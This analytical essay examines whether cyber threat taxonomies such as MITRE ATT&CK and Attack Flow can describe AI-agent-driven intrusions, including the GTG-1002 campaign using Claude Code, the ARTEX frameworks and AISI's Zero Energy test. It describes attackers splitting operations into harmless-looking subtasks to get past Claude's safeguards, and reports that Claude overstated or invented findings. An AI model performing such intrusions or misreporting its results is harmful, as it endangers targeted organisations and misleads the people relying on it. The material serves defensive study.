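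Guru and colleagues think the jump of 23 percentage points reflects more people using Claude for live operations. The increases in Account Discovery and Automated Exfiltration fit that explanation but are small by comparison. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at noticing people working quietly inside networks, more of them would appear in the second half even if attackers had not changed. Claude also became more capable during the year, and the score includes points for what the model can do, so an identical request might have scored higher in February than in the previous April.

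Evidence from outside Anthropic makes it more likely that the increase is real but does not confirm its size. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported in May that attackers were moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. The report drew on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant had investigated and on misuse of Google's Gemini models, so it did not depend on Anthropic's detection or scoring.

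### Evidence from other organisations

Anthropic supplied the banned accounts that Verizon analyzed and had already sorted their activity into ATT&CK techniques, so Verizon's analysis is not an independent mapping. But Verizon also compared that activity with its own collection of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from nearly a hundred contributors.

Of the methods for getting into a network that account holders asked AI to help with, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploiting software flaws. Among the breaches in Verizon's data, phishing's share stayed at 16% from the year before, while the share that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. Heavy use of AI for a technique therefore does not guarantee that the technique will cause a larger share of breaches. Defenders can use a study of accounts to see what attackers are attempting, but they need records from victims to learn which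 attempts succeed.

*A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) maps ordinary threat reports to 269 techniques and sub-techniques across all 15 current tactics. Its largest tactic is Stealth, one of the two that replaced Defense Evasion. It is therefore normal for attack data to span every tactic and emphasize evasion, as Anthropic's accounts do, and neither pattern needs an explanation specific to AI.

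The individual techniques differ more. Data Encrypted for Impact, the technique behind ransomware, is among the five most frequent in the threat reports, but the whole Impact tactic, which includes it, makes up only 2.8% of Anthropic's observations. The most likely reason is that victims report how an attack ended, while an AI company mostly sees the early stages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It found that AI had made attackers more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, which all come early in an attack.

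The closest thing to an independent mapping by another AI company is an older, less detailed analysis from Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat analysts. It found examples for every stage of the kill chain, such as researching a target's infrastructure for reconnaissance and searching large stores of data for sensitive documents at the final stage.

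Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to identify the stages of the kill chain where AI would help attackers most, not to test whether the chain was complete. They gave examples for each stage but did not count how many attempts fit none of them. Their work gives the same limited support as Anthropic's study to the claim that existing categories cover AI-enabled attacks. It also shows that even familiar activities do not always have one obvious place, since it lists reverse-engineering the software that protects a company's computers under both reconnaissance and delivery.

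OpenAI has found ATT&CK, the standard list of attacker techniques, insufficient for at least some purposes. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who used ChatGPT to produce convincing false résumés in bulk and apply for remote jobs. OpenAI sorted their activity under "LLM ATT&CK Framework" categories, which describe how people misuse language models. This is some evidence of a gap, although a fraudulent job application is very different from the network intrusions that ATT&CK was mainly built to describe.

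All of these collections start from activity already identified as malicious. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) instead describes 230,935 session logs from an open-source agent framework for security work, which the robot-security company Alias Robotics collected over fourteen months from users in 123 countries. The logs include failed steps as well as successful ones, so a researcher could look for behaviour that has no label. However, many of the users were professional testers or people practising on exercises, so the logs would be a better guide to what agents do during an attack than to what criminals want agents to do.

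## Whether one agent linking every step needs a category of its own

The case with the highest risk score in Anthropic's study was an espionage campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic named GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

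Guru and colleagues think ATT&CK can list the actions in this campaign but can't record that an AI agent linked them together, which they think is what made the campaign dangerous. Whether that calls for a new category depends on how much of the linking the agent really did and on what a defender could do with the label.

### What the agent decided and what people kept

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The table shows how the group divided the work.

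| Part of the operation | Claude Code | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing organisations | Almost nothing | Entered each target, and told Claude they were security testers |
| Reconnaissance | Listed services, mapped networks and looked for weaknesses | Almost nothing |
| Breaking in | Wrote, tested and ran the attack code | Approved the attack |
| Using stolen credentials | Extracted them and worked out what each one opened | Authorised their use, especially on sensitive systems |
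| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes.

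The attack was autonomous, though people directed it. *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, objects that it "wasn't quite autonomous nor fully agentic". The objection has some merit, because people stepped in between finding a weakness and exploiting it, between stealing credentials and using them, and between collecting data and removing it, which are some of the links that a category for orchestration would describe. But approving a plan is much less work than making one, and someone who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of an agent's work can stop the attack but can hardly redesign it.

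Inside a network, the agent had more freedom. Guru and colleagues describe how it exploited a public web server to send requests to the victim's internal cloud systems. It collected keys and access tokens there and used them to reach more machines. When it found unexpected systems, such as one for signing software packages, it changed its approach without waiting for an operator.

Claude kept structured text files of the services it had found, the credentials and data it had taken, the methods it had used and how far the attack had progressed. A new session could use these files to resume the work, even days later. The files also let one human operator take over from another, and Anthropic found signs that the group eventually passed its access to other teams.

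This is reasoning continuity in practice, although no single AI had to understand the whole attack. The group's software split the operation into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. The software also tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. An instance that tested a password might have had no information about the espionage. A category for this behaviour would therefore have to describe the whole system, including its records, not just the model.

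Anthropic also reports that Claude, the agent, frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Continuity can make such errors worse, because a written record preserves them. If one session at the pump firm wrongly notes that the clerk's password opens the file server, later sessions will start from that mistake until one of them checks. But these were the limits of a model from 2025. Ten months later, agents broke into Hugging Face without a human approving any step.

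### Two mappings of the same campaign

Guru and colleagues found 30 techniques across 13 tactics in the GTG-1002 campaign, a profile similar to that of dozens of medium-risk accounts. GTG-1002 still received the maximum risk score of 100, which they attribute to the way its agent chained the techniques together.

The score is weak evidence for that explanation. A state-sponsored espionage group would probably get most of the points for intent, skill and evasion however it linked its steps. Other points depend directly on how much the AI contributed. The 30 techniques show that a list of techniques doesn't distinguish this campaign from others, but they don't show that orchestration is what the list is missing.

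MITRE's own mapping of the case, the ATT&CK entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, has 26 rows covering 22 techniques, because four techniques have two rows each. The machine-readable version, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, has the same 26 rows and uses version 19 of ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues used version 18, so their 30 cannot include Generate Content, which MITRE added later.

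The bigger difference is that MITRE's entry omits all three techniques that Guru and colleagues give as examples of the operational techniques GTG-1002 used: logging in to other machines over SSH (a standard remote-login protocol), exploiting remote services, and archiving collected data. The first two belong to the Lateral Movement tactic. MITRE's entry lists no techniques from that tactic, although its summary says the operation included lateral movement. An analyst who searched MITRE's rows for lateral movement, the best warning sign in Anthropic's wider study, would therefore not find it in the most dangerous case.

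The mappings most likely differ because the mappers had different material. Every row in MITRE's entry cites Anthropic's November 2025 report, which describes the agent trying stolen credentials on internal systems but doesn't mention SSH. MITRE filed this under Valid Accounts, which is also correct. Guru and colleagues could see what the accounts had asked Claude to do. So the omissions don't show that ATT&CK lacks the right categories, and a single case can't show how often mappers disagree.

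Both mappings do have the same gap, however. MITRE mentions autonomy and continuity only in the free-text notes beside its techniques.

| Technique in MITRE's entry | What the note adds |
|---|---|
| Automated Collection | Claude Code collected and processed large volumes of data "without human direction" |
| Compromise Infrastructure: Server | The servers kept the state of the operation across sessions |
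| Generate Content | Claude Code documented every phase, including credentials and the progress of the attack |
| Exfiltration Over Web Service | The adversary reviewed and approved a summary before the data left |

None of these techniques describes the behaviour in its note. Automated Collection would fit a simple script that copies every PDF on a computer. Compromise Infrastructure covers taking over other people's servers, but Anthropic describes dedicated testing systems and doesn't say that the group stole them. According to the definition reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, Generate Content covers material that supports targeting and operations, such as false personas and social engineering content. The agent's working notes instead recorded where later sessions should resume.

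An analyst therefore can't search ATT&CK's technique IDs for campaigns in which an agent kept a shared record. The entry also doesn't show the order of the steps, because MITRE lists the techniques alphabetically. Account Discovery, which the agent carried out inside the victims' networks, comes before the scanning that helped it get in. All 26 notes name "the adversary" as the actor and Claude Code as a tool, so the rows look much the same whether a person or the agent chose the step.

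### The proposed categories

In their June report, Guru and colleagues propose adding "cross-cutting" categories to ATT&CK for agentic, autonomous and decision-making behaviour. Each category would describe behaviour that runs through several tactics, unlike OS Credential Dumping, which sits under one. Analysts would use these categories alongside the existing techniques.

Their examples include orchestrating a whole kill chain, choosing targets autonomously and changing course in real time. They do not draft definitions, but the theft at the pump firm shows roughly how such categories might work. Orchestration would apply if an agent linked the steps from the false invoice to the stolen drawings, and choice of targets would apply if the agent itself picked the firm. A change of course might be the agent's decision to try the backup server after the file server rejected its password.

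GTG-1002 is good evidence that an agent can change course, since it adapted to systems it had not expected. It is reasonable evidence for orchestration, though people approved the main transitions. It is poor evidence for choice of targets, because people named the organisations and the agent chose only among the systems inside them. The agents at Hugging Face are a better example of target choice, since nobody had told them to attack that company. MITRE would have to decide whether a "target" means an organisation, a machine or both before analysts could apply the category consistently.

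One argument for recording continuity is that it can change how a defender needs to respond. Suppose the pump firm discovers an intruder in the clerk's account. Closing the account may force the intruder to start over if it has kept no record of what it found. But if it has kept a full record, a new session can return with every other password the last one collected, and closing one account will achieve little unless the firm also finds and changes all of those passwords together. The two intrusions could have identical ATT&CK rows until the firm closes the account.

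But the reason to remove the agent from every account at once is the record it keeps, and a human team that kept equally good notes would call for the same response. Incident responders already try to do this with well-organised human intruders.

### Human teams and invisible decisions

Critics of the proposal can add that espionage groups have always planned operations, divided up the work and changed course when something failed, and that ATT&CK has worked without a category for any of this. If MITRE created one only for AI, it would separate GTG-1002 from a human team that linked its steps just as well. If the category also covered human teams, most competent groups would qualify, and the label would distinguish them no better than a count of their techniques does. Analysts need a measure of degree, such as how much an attacker used of what it learned.

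A simple label for AI orchestration might also lose its value quickly. In its summary of the June report, Anthropic expected the software that attackers build around a model to be a more durable sign of high risk than the techniques they use. GTG-1002 had to build that software itself. By November 2026, CISA was warning about ready-made frameworks, and Zurier lists Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI among them. An attacker who downloads one of these gets much of the orchestration with it. The category might still be worth having for coverage, but it would become less useful for identifying dangerous attackers.

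Another objection is that a decision leaves no direct trace for a defender. ATT&CK links its techniques to the kinds of records in which a defender might find them. MITRE counts 106 of these "data components", such as process creation and network traffic flow, in the Enterprise part of version 20. A log can show that somebody logged in to the backup server, but not why they chose that server.

Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* therefore recommends watching for an account that is used from the wrong place or accesses something it has never used before, whoever the attacker is. Vectra AI sells software that detects this, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.

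The objection is not decisive, because ATT&CK already contains techniques that victims can't see, such as Query Public AI Services. A series of events can also reveal a decision indirectly. If an intruder opens a file that contains a password for the backup server, then logs in there without trying anything else, the file probably led to the login. But the logs may not show whether a person, an agent or a script linked the two steps.

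Anthropic had better evidence. It saw thousands of requests, at peak several operations a second, and it could compare the volume of data going into Claude with the text coming out. The comparison suggested that Claude was analysing stolen information, not explaining things to a human reader. A victim would see only the rapid activity, which is proof of automation but not of decision-making, since the Slammer worm was also extremely fast and made no decisions.

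Forrester says that AI vendors are the only parties with enough visibility into how attackers try to use their models. AI companies would therefore probably benefit most from the proposed categories. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is already developing signals for multistep autonomous execution and AI-directed changes of course. With shared labels, Anthropic could compare its cases with those of OpenAI or Google. The pump firm would benefit only if the AI companies passed on what they learned. When attackers run an open model on their own computers, no AI company sees the model's decisions.

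### What Attack Flow records

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also has an existing language, Attack Flow, for describing how the steps of an attack fit together, and it comes with a drawing tool. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) announced its fourth version in July, in *Attack Flow*. They start from much the same complaint as Anthropic, that a list of techniques does not show what made the next step possible or where a defender could have interrupted the attack.

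Haase (2025), in *Update on Attack Flow*, gives the example of four actions: transferring a tool onto a machine, running PowerShell, encoding text and scanning ports. An administrator might do any one of these for an innocent reason, but a defender who sees that each led to the next has much better grounds for suspicion.

A flow consists mainly of actions, conditions and operators. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction* explains that an arrow between two actions means that the second cannot happen until the first succeeds, which is a stronger claim than that one came before the other. A condition splits the path according to whether something is true. An operator, AND or OR, joins paths together again. A short flow might look like this:

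- **A:** The attacker sends an email to steal a password.
- **Condition:** The attacker has a password. If true, go to C. If false, go to B.
- **B:** The attacker guesses common passwords.
- **C:** The attacker logs in, which requires A or B to have succeeded.
- **D:** The attacker copies the files, which requires C.

In logical notation, C requires A ∨ B, and D requires C. An ATT&CK list would contain the same four actions without these relations. The flow, unlike the list, shows a defender that a better mail filter will not be enough, because the attacker can still guess a password. It also shows that a second login check at C could stop both routes.

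But it has no standard place to record who or what chose B after A failed. The specification, Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Language*, gives each action fields for its name, tactic, technique, description, start and end times, commands, assets and effects. An analyst can explain in the description why the attacker did something, or link the flow to a threat actor. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices* suggests putting attribution in the description of the whole flow. Both descriptions are free text, as in MITRE's entry for GTG-1002.

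Version 4 partly solves this by letting analysts now define a tag once and attach it to many parts of a flow. Cunningham and Robbins's examples include tags for whether anyone detected an action and whether a patch is still needed. The pump firm could create a tag for "chosen by an agent", but nobody could compare results across firms unless others adopted the same tag.

Conditions can't fill the gap either, because Attack Flow records that a path branched but not whether the branch existed before the attack began. One of the Center's example flows describes NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. NotPetya had two ways to gain higher privileges, and which of them it could use depended on the Windows privileges it already had. Its developers had written both routes in advance, so nobody was making a decision when the path split. An agent that invented a second route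 after the first one failed could produce a flow with the same structure.

It could still be a good basis for measuring continuity. Suppose two intruders at the pump firm use the same nine techniques and each make ten discoveries, such as a password or a server address. If later actions depend on eight of the discoveries in one flow and only two in the other, the first intrusion is much more tightly linked, whoever was behind it. The optional start and end times would also show how long each intruder took to use a discovery.

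Such a measure would need fairly complete logs, and the tool's suggestions for filling gaps might distort it. Version 4 uses a model trained on threat reports and detection data to suggest techniques that an analyst may have missed. If those reports mostly describe human intruders, the suggestions could make an agent's attack look more conventional than it was.

Attack Flow can already show how the steps depend on one another, so it meets much of the demand for an orchestration category. One more field could fill the narrower gap that remains by recording whether a person, a script or an agent chose each step. The field would need to allow "unknown", because a victim with only its own logs often couldn't tell.

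### MITRE's response so far

In June, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was in "active conversations" with MITRE about how ATT&CK could capture this behaviour. No public result has followed. The notes for version 20, which MITRE released in October, mention no cross-cutting category and do not list Anthropic as a contributor.

By early December, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page listed an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can make decisions and act without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped those incidents to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. None of the listed posts announces an ATT&CK category for orchestration.

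Four months is a short time between a proposal and a release, given that MITRE took about two years to add an entry for asking chatbots about targets. MITRE's silence could mean that it has rejected the idea, is still working on definitions, or prefers to leave sequences to Attack Flow. If it keeps to its usual timetable, its next major release will come in about April 2027.

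## Whether greater speed and scale change the defence or only its settings

A victim's logs usually show when an intruder took a step but rarely why, so defenders can measure speed and scale much more easily than reasoning continuity. The implications for the taxonomies are less clear. A firm whose attackers have become many times faster may only need to change some numbers in its plans, or it may need to defend itself differently.

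### How fast the recorded attacks were

In September 2026 Google described an apparently financially motivated attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure that spring and used it to attack others. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* reports that the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that harvested thousands of login credentials, all in less than six hours. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and written instructions for agents. The agents then fixed their own errors and switched network addresses without an operator. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the case mattered because of how quickly and independently the attack ran, and saw no new hacking technique in it.

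The largest cases involve ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework that a developer released in July for authorised security tests. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after criminals and spies began using it, but copies kept circulating. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

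In one campaign the FBI describes, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT management software company, and used it to access more than 2,250 tenants, the separate cloud environments of individual customers. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group several times went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours, although most of its targeting failed.

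Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls these attacks "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". But Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework to speed up their existing workflows. Microsoft's description is closer to CISA's finding that the techniques have not changed.

Microsoft has also published a minute-by-minute account of an attack that used a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, against an internet provider. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) gives the timings, which appear below with the others.

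| Case | What the clock measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's credential theft | Planning, building and running the campaign | Under 6 hours |
| Storm-0940 with ARTEX, fastest cases | First targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| CyberStrikeAI at an internet provider | First recovered command to querying subscriber records | Within 7 minutes |
| The same attack | First recovered command to control programs on three more servers | 13 minutes |

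These times are measured between different points in each attack, so the table does not show which attacker was fastest. For example, the internet provider's figures leave out any preparation before the first recovered command. The ARTEX figure describes the group's quickest successes, and neither Microsoft nor the FBI gives a typical time for all the group's intrusions. The table is good evidence that agents can finish important parts of an attack within hours or minutes, but not of how often they do.

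### Simulated attacks and their cost

Tests can measure every attempt, including slow and failed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked three OpenAI models to take control of the network's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier AISI networks, this one had no weak route deliberately built in.

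| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The medians come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would happen less than one time in twenty if its true success rate were below 78%, but this does not prove that it always succeeds.

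At the median price, $10,000 would pay for nearly sixty attempts. That price covers only use of the model, and the test gave the attacker several advantages. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. One of Windows' protections for stored credentials was also off because it did not work well in the simulation.

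The most important limitation for questions about speed is that no person or AI agent was investigating alerts or removing the intruder, though the network did have automated protection software. The results show how long the models need when nobody interrupts them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection on a live network.

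### Other causes of speed and scale

Attackers also became faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Criminals often divide an intrusion between two groups, one that breaks in and one that steals data or encrypts files. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the median time between the first group's break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This change, by a factor of at least 1,300, is bigger than any measured for agents.

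Mandiant attributes the faster hand-off between the two groups to closer cooperation. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, and now it installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* interprets the hand-off time as a measure of how efficient the process is rather than how inventive the attackers are. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

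The 22 seconds measure only how soon a second group could act, and that group may then wait for weeks. Intrusions became slower in 2025 by another of Mandiant's measures, the median time an intruder spent inside a network before discovery, which rose from 11 days to 14. Much of the rise came from attackers with little use for speed, namely spies and North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs. The median was 122 days in both kinds of case.

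Attackers can also reach many victims without AI agents by compromising a shared supplier. This is partly how Storm-0940 reached so many tenants. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers did the same without AI agents when they hid malicious code in an update to software from SolarWinds, another maker of IT management tools, and about 18,000 customers installed it. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute for the ARTEX campaign, in which agents worked at a scale that would be hard to match by hand. But an ordinary script can also try passwords quickly, so the rate alone does not show how much the AI contributed.

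Officials also cite the surge in newly discovered software flaws as evidence that AI is transforming attack and defence. According to Martin, Richard Horne of the NCSC warned in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand the month before.

More known flaws could mean more attacks. If the total doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 (invented figures) and attackers still exploited 1% of them, they would exploit 1,000 flaws instead of 500. But a count of flaws is a poor measure of attacks, because a flaw used once counts the same as one used against thousands of firms. When Horne gave the warning, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the discoveries, but three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. Horne also said that AI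 was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, so the surge in discoveries is probably better evidence that software makers are using AI than that attackers are using it at scale.

### A race between the attacker and the defender

Whatever makes attackers faster, a simple model shows how much the speed matters. Suppose an attack takes A hours on average, and the defender takes D hours on average to notice it and shut the intruder out. Suppose also that both times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an attack still under way is as likely to finish in the next minute as it was an hour ago, and the same goes for the response. Attacks then finish at a rate of 1/A per hour and responses at a rate of 1/D. The chance that the response finishes first is its share of the combined rate:

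P(containment) = (1/D) / (1/A + 1/D) = A / (A + D)

If the pump firm takes four hours to respond and the attack takes 24, the chance of containing it in time is 24/28, or 86%. If the attack takes 30 minutes, the chance falls to 0.5/4.5, or 11%. The table gives the chance for other combinations. All these numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured A and D across a representative set of intrusions.

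| Average attack time | Response in 4 hours | Response in 30 minutes | Response in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 86% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 92% | 99% |
| 3 hours | 43% | 86% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 11% | 50% | 86% |

The firm's chance of success depends only on the ratio of its response time to the attack's duration. To keep that chance at 86%, the firm must respond in a sixth of the time the attack takes, which means five minutes for a half-hour attack.

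The assumption that times are exponentially distributed affects the results for slow attacks more than for fast ones. If every attack took exactly its average time and only the response time varied, the firm would contain 99.8% of the 24-hour attacks and 12% of the half-hour ones, so the share contained would fall even more steeply as attacks got faster.

Noise could help the defender. The FBI says ARTEX produces large amounts of traffic that may trigger alerts, and Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports Google's view that such tools trade stealth for speed. Suppose the pump firm spends three of its four hours noticing the intruder and one removing it. If a noisy agent sets off an alarm almost immediately, D falls to about an hour, and the firm's chance against a half-hour attack rises from 11% to 33%. Noise doesn't shorten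 the remaining hour, which is the time people take to remove the intruder.

The model also helps interpret Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, but its median time was 15.4 hours. If that were also the average, a team that responds in four hours would stop about 79% of such attacks. The attacker would then need about five attempts for each success, at a total cost of roughly $800, which is too low to reassure most companies.

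#### Many targets

Scale multiplies these odds. Let N be the number of firms an attacker tries and p the fraction in which it gains a first foothold. The expected number of successful thefts is

N × p × D / (A + D)

Suppose a gang working by hand tries 100 pump makers and gets into ten, and each attack takes 24 hours. If every firm responds in four hours, the gang should succeed at an average of 1.4 firms. With agents, the gang tries 10,000 firms and gets into 1,000, and each attack takes half an hour. If the response time stays the same, it should succeed at 889.

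That is about 620 times as many thefts. The number of targets accounts for a factor of 100 and speed for only about six. Greater speed could never contribute more than a factor of seven, because one in seven of the slow attacks already succeeded. Scale has no such limit until the gang runs out of firms worth robbing. Governments and insurers should therefore worry more about scale, because they have to consider the total. For a single firm, greater scale only means more frequent attempts, and once an intruder is inside, the outcome depends on speed.

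#### Where the next pound should go

The same formula shows how the best investment can change. The table shows how many of 1,000 attempted break-ins end in theft, assuming 100 gain a foothold.

| What defenders change | Thefts if attacks take 24 hours | Thefts if attacks take 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 89 |
| Halve the response time to two hours | 8 | 80 |
| Halve the number of footholds | 7 | 44 |
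| Cut the response time to five minutes | Fewer than 1 | 14 |

Against slow attackers, responding faster prevents almost as many thefts as keeping more of them out. Against fast attackers, halving the response time prevents only nine thefts, while halving the number of footholds prevents about 45. CyberInsider also concludes from Google's six-hour case that prevention matters more when attacks are faster.

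The FBI's alert gives some evidence that prevention works against agents. In its account of ARTEX intrusions, protection software on individual machines blocked attempts to move to the servers that control a Windows network. The agents also listed the machines without it. A firm that protects 95 of its 100 computers may therefore get much less than 95% of the benefit, since an agent can look for the other five.

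In both columns, however, the five-minute response in the table's last row beats halving the footholds. No human team can reliably respond that quickly overnight, so the response would have to be automatic. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* argues for automation and says defenders need agents to fight agents. Alias Robotics reports that adding AI defenders to simulated networks cut attackers' success rate from 100% to between 0 and 55%. Both companies sell security products, and Alias Robotics' results vary too widely to be much of a guide.

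Automated responses can do harm that the formula leaves out. A system that locks accounts within minutes will sometimes lock out the pump firm's own administrator in the middle of a delivery, whereas attackers don't have to care what their agents break. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a similar warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC, who thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If Chismon is right, many firms will find prevention more practical than a fully automatic response, even though the automatic response looks better in theory.

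### Is the shift to prevention a failure of guidance?

The categories stay the same in all of these calculations. But a firm that has spent most of its budget on analysts may now have spent it badly, and one could reasonably ask whether the taxonomy should have shown this.

The taxonomies are arguably incomplete here, because they don't show when greater speed has weakened a defence. ATT&CK lists detections and mitigations for a technique side by side, and Hutchins and colleagues list "detect" next to "deny", but neither indicates that detection has lost most of its value. The labels also don't show when an estimate is out of date. Between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, the median time to take over Zero Energy fell by nearly two thirds, while every label stayed the same. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports the NCSC's view that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier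 is now likely to be out of date. A firm could check its defences carefully against the current version of ATT&CK without noticing that its risk analysis had this problem.

But ATT&CK and the kill chain were never presented as ways to estimate timing, and a firm that corrects its own estimates can keep all its categories and still choose well. For example, the race formula favours prevention once the firm enters the new value of A, and it has no input for whether the attacker is an agent. For budget decisions, then, speed and scale change only the settings, although the right settings can lead to a very different defence.

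Once an attack has begun, greater speed can change the defence itself and not only its settings. Suppose the pump firm sees someone copy the administrator's password. If the intruder is a patient spy, responders may do best to watch quietly for a day and find every account the spy controls, because closing one would alert the spy. If the intruder is a fast agent, it would take the firm's drawings within that day, so responders need to shut it out at once. The two attacks have the same label but need opposite responses, which is a sign that the taxonomy is missing a category.

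But the missing distinction is pace, and a defender can measure it from the logs without deciding whether the intruder is human. The Diamond Model already records start and end times. An ATT&CK user would have to add them, but that would be a modest addition. A rule such as "if two steps come less than a minute apart, lock first and investigate later" would then cover a fast script as well as an agent.

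The kill chain has a more specific problem because its guidance depends on the stages happening in order. At the internet provider, the framework collected data, spread to other servers and set up a relay all at the same time. An analyst who found the relay would place the intruder at the command-and-control stage and expect the theft to come later, but the subscriber queries had begun within the first seven minutes. A human team could also divide its work this way, but one person at a keyboard mostly couldn't, and the kill chain was designed with human hands on a keyboard in mind.

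### What is new in the advice

If agents required a different defence, the official advice should differ too. Mandiant's recommendations are a useful baseline for comparison because they are based on breaches from 2025, most of which it does not attribute to AI.

| Subject | Mandiant's advice | Advice for agent-driven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the internet | Patch rapidly and isolate exposed servers | Expose less and patch within hours |
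| Accounts and credentials | Give each account the least access it needs, and watch for odd behaviour | Restrict cloud credentials and replace any that leak |
| Minor alerts | Treat them as urgent, and act before a person takes over the intrusion | Respond automatically, at machine speed |
| AI tools | Monitor prompts and what the tools access | Protect the files that configure agents |
| Sign-in limits | – | Set limits that slow software down |

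The entry on patching comes from KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), which summarises what the NCSC recommended after the Zero Energy results. fromIT, a small security firm, says none of the NCSC's advice is new and that the agency only wants organisations to follow it faster. The table mostly supports this. Even the advice to treat minor alerts as urgent predates the agents. Mandiant gives it because of the 22-second handovers between criminal groups.

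Defending faster can still require a different way of working. A firm that patches monthly can test each update first and install it on a quiet weekend. One that has to patch within hours needs automatic updates, a way to undo them, and somebody with the authority to interrupt production. CISA similarly advises deciding in advance who may carry out containment measures, so that the slowest human decision is made before the attack.

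Binary Defense disagrees that speed is the main issue. It argues that attacks like the GTG-1002 espionage campaign change "the detection posture, not just the detection speed", because each step looks routine and analysts have to connect events across the whole network to see the campaign. That approach is sensible, but it responds to how an agent links its steps, so defenders would need it against a slow agent too.

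The limits on sign-ins are the most original item. trackr.live's *Countering Adversary AI Agents That Run the Whole Operation*, a post on a security blog, points out that an agent can't work faster than it gets answers, and that most organisations set their limits for people's convenience. Throttling requests lengthens the attack and so raises A, whereas most other response measures lower D. If limits stretched a half-hour attack to three hours, the pump firm's chance of containing it with a four-hour response would rise from 11% to 43%. The firm's staff, who sign in a few times a day, would hardly notice the limits.

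Detecting an attacker by its speed may not work when the attacker has many targets. If Storm-0940's 2,900 attempts a minute were spread evenly over 2,250 tenants, each tenant would see little more than one a minute, and an employee who had forgotten a password could make as many. Only the cloud provider, which sees all the tenants together, could tell that the attempts came from a machine.

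## Whether technical skill still tells attackers apart

Defenders have long sorted attackers by skill, assuming that an attack is about as sophisticated as the people behind it. A breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 puts that assumption in doubt, because one person using two commercial AI models apparently did the work of a team.

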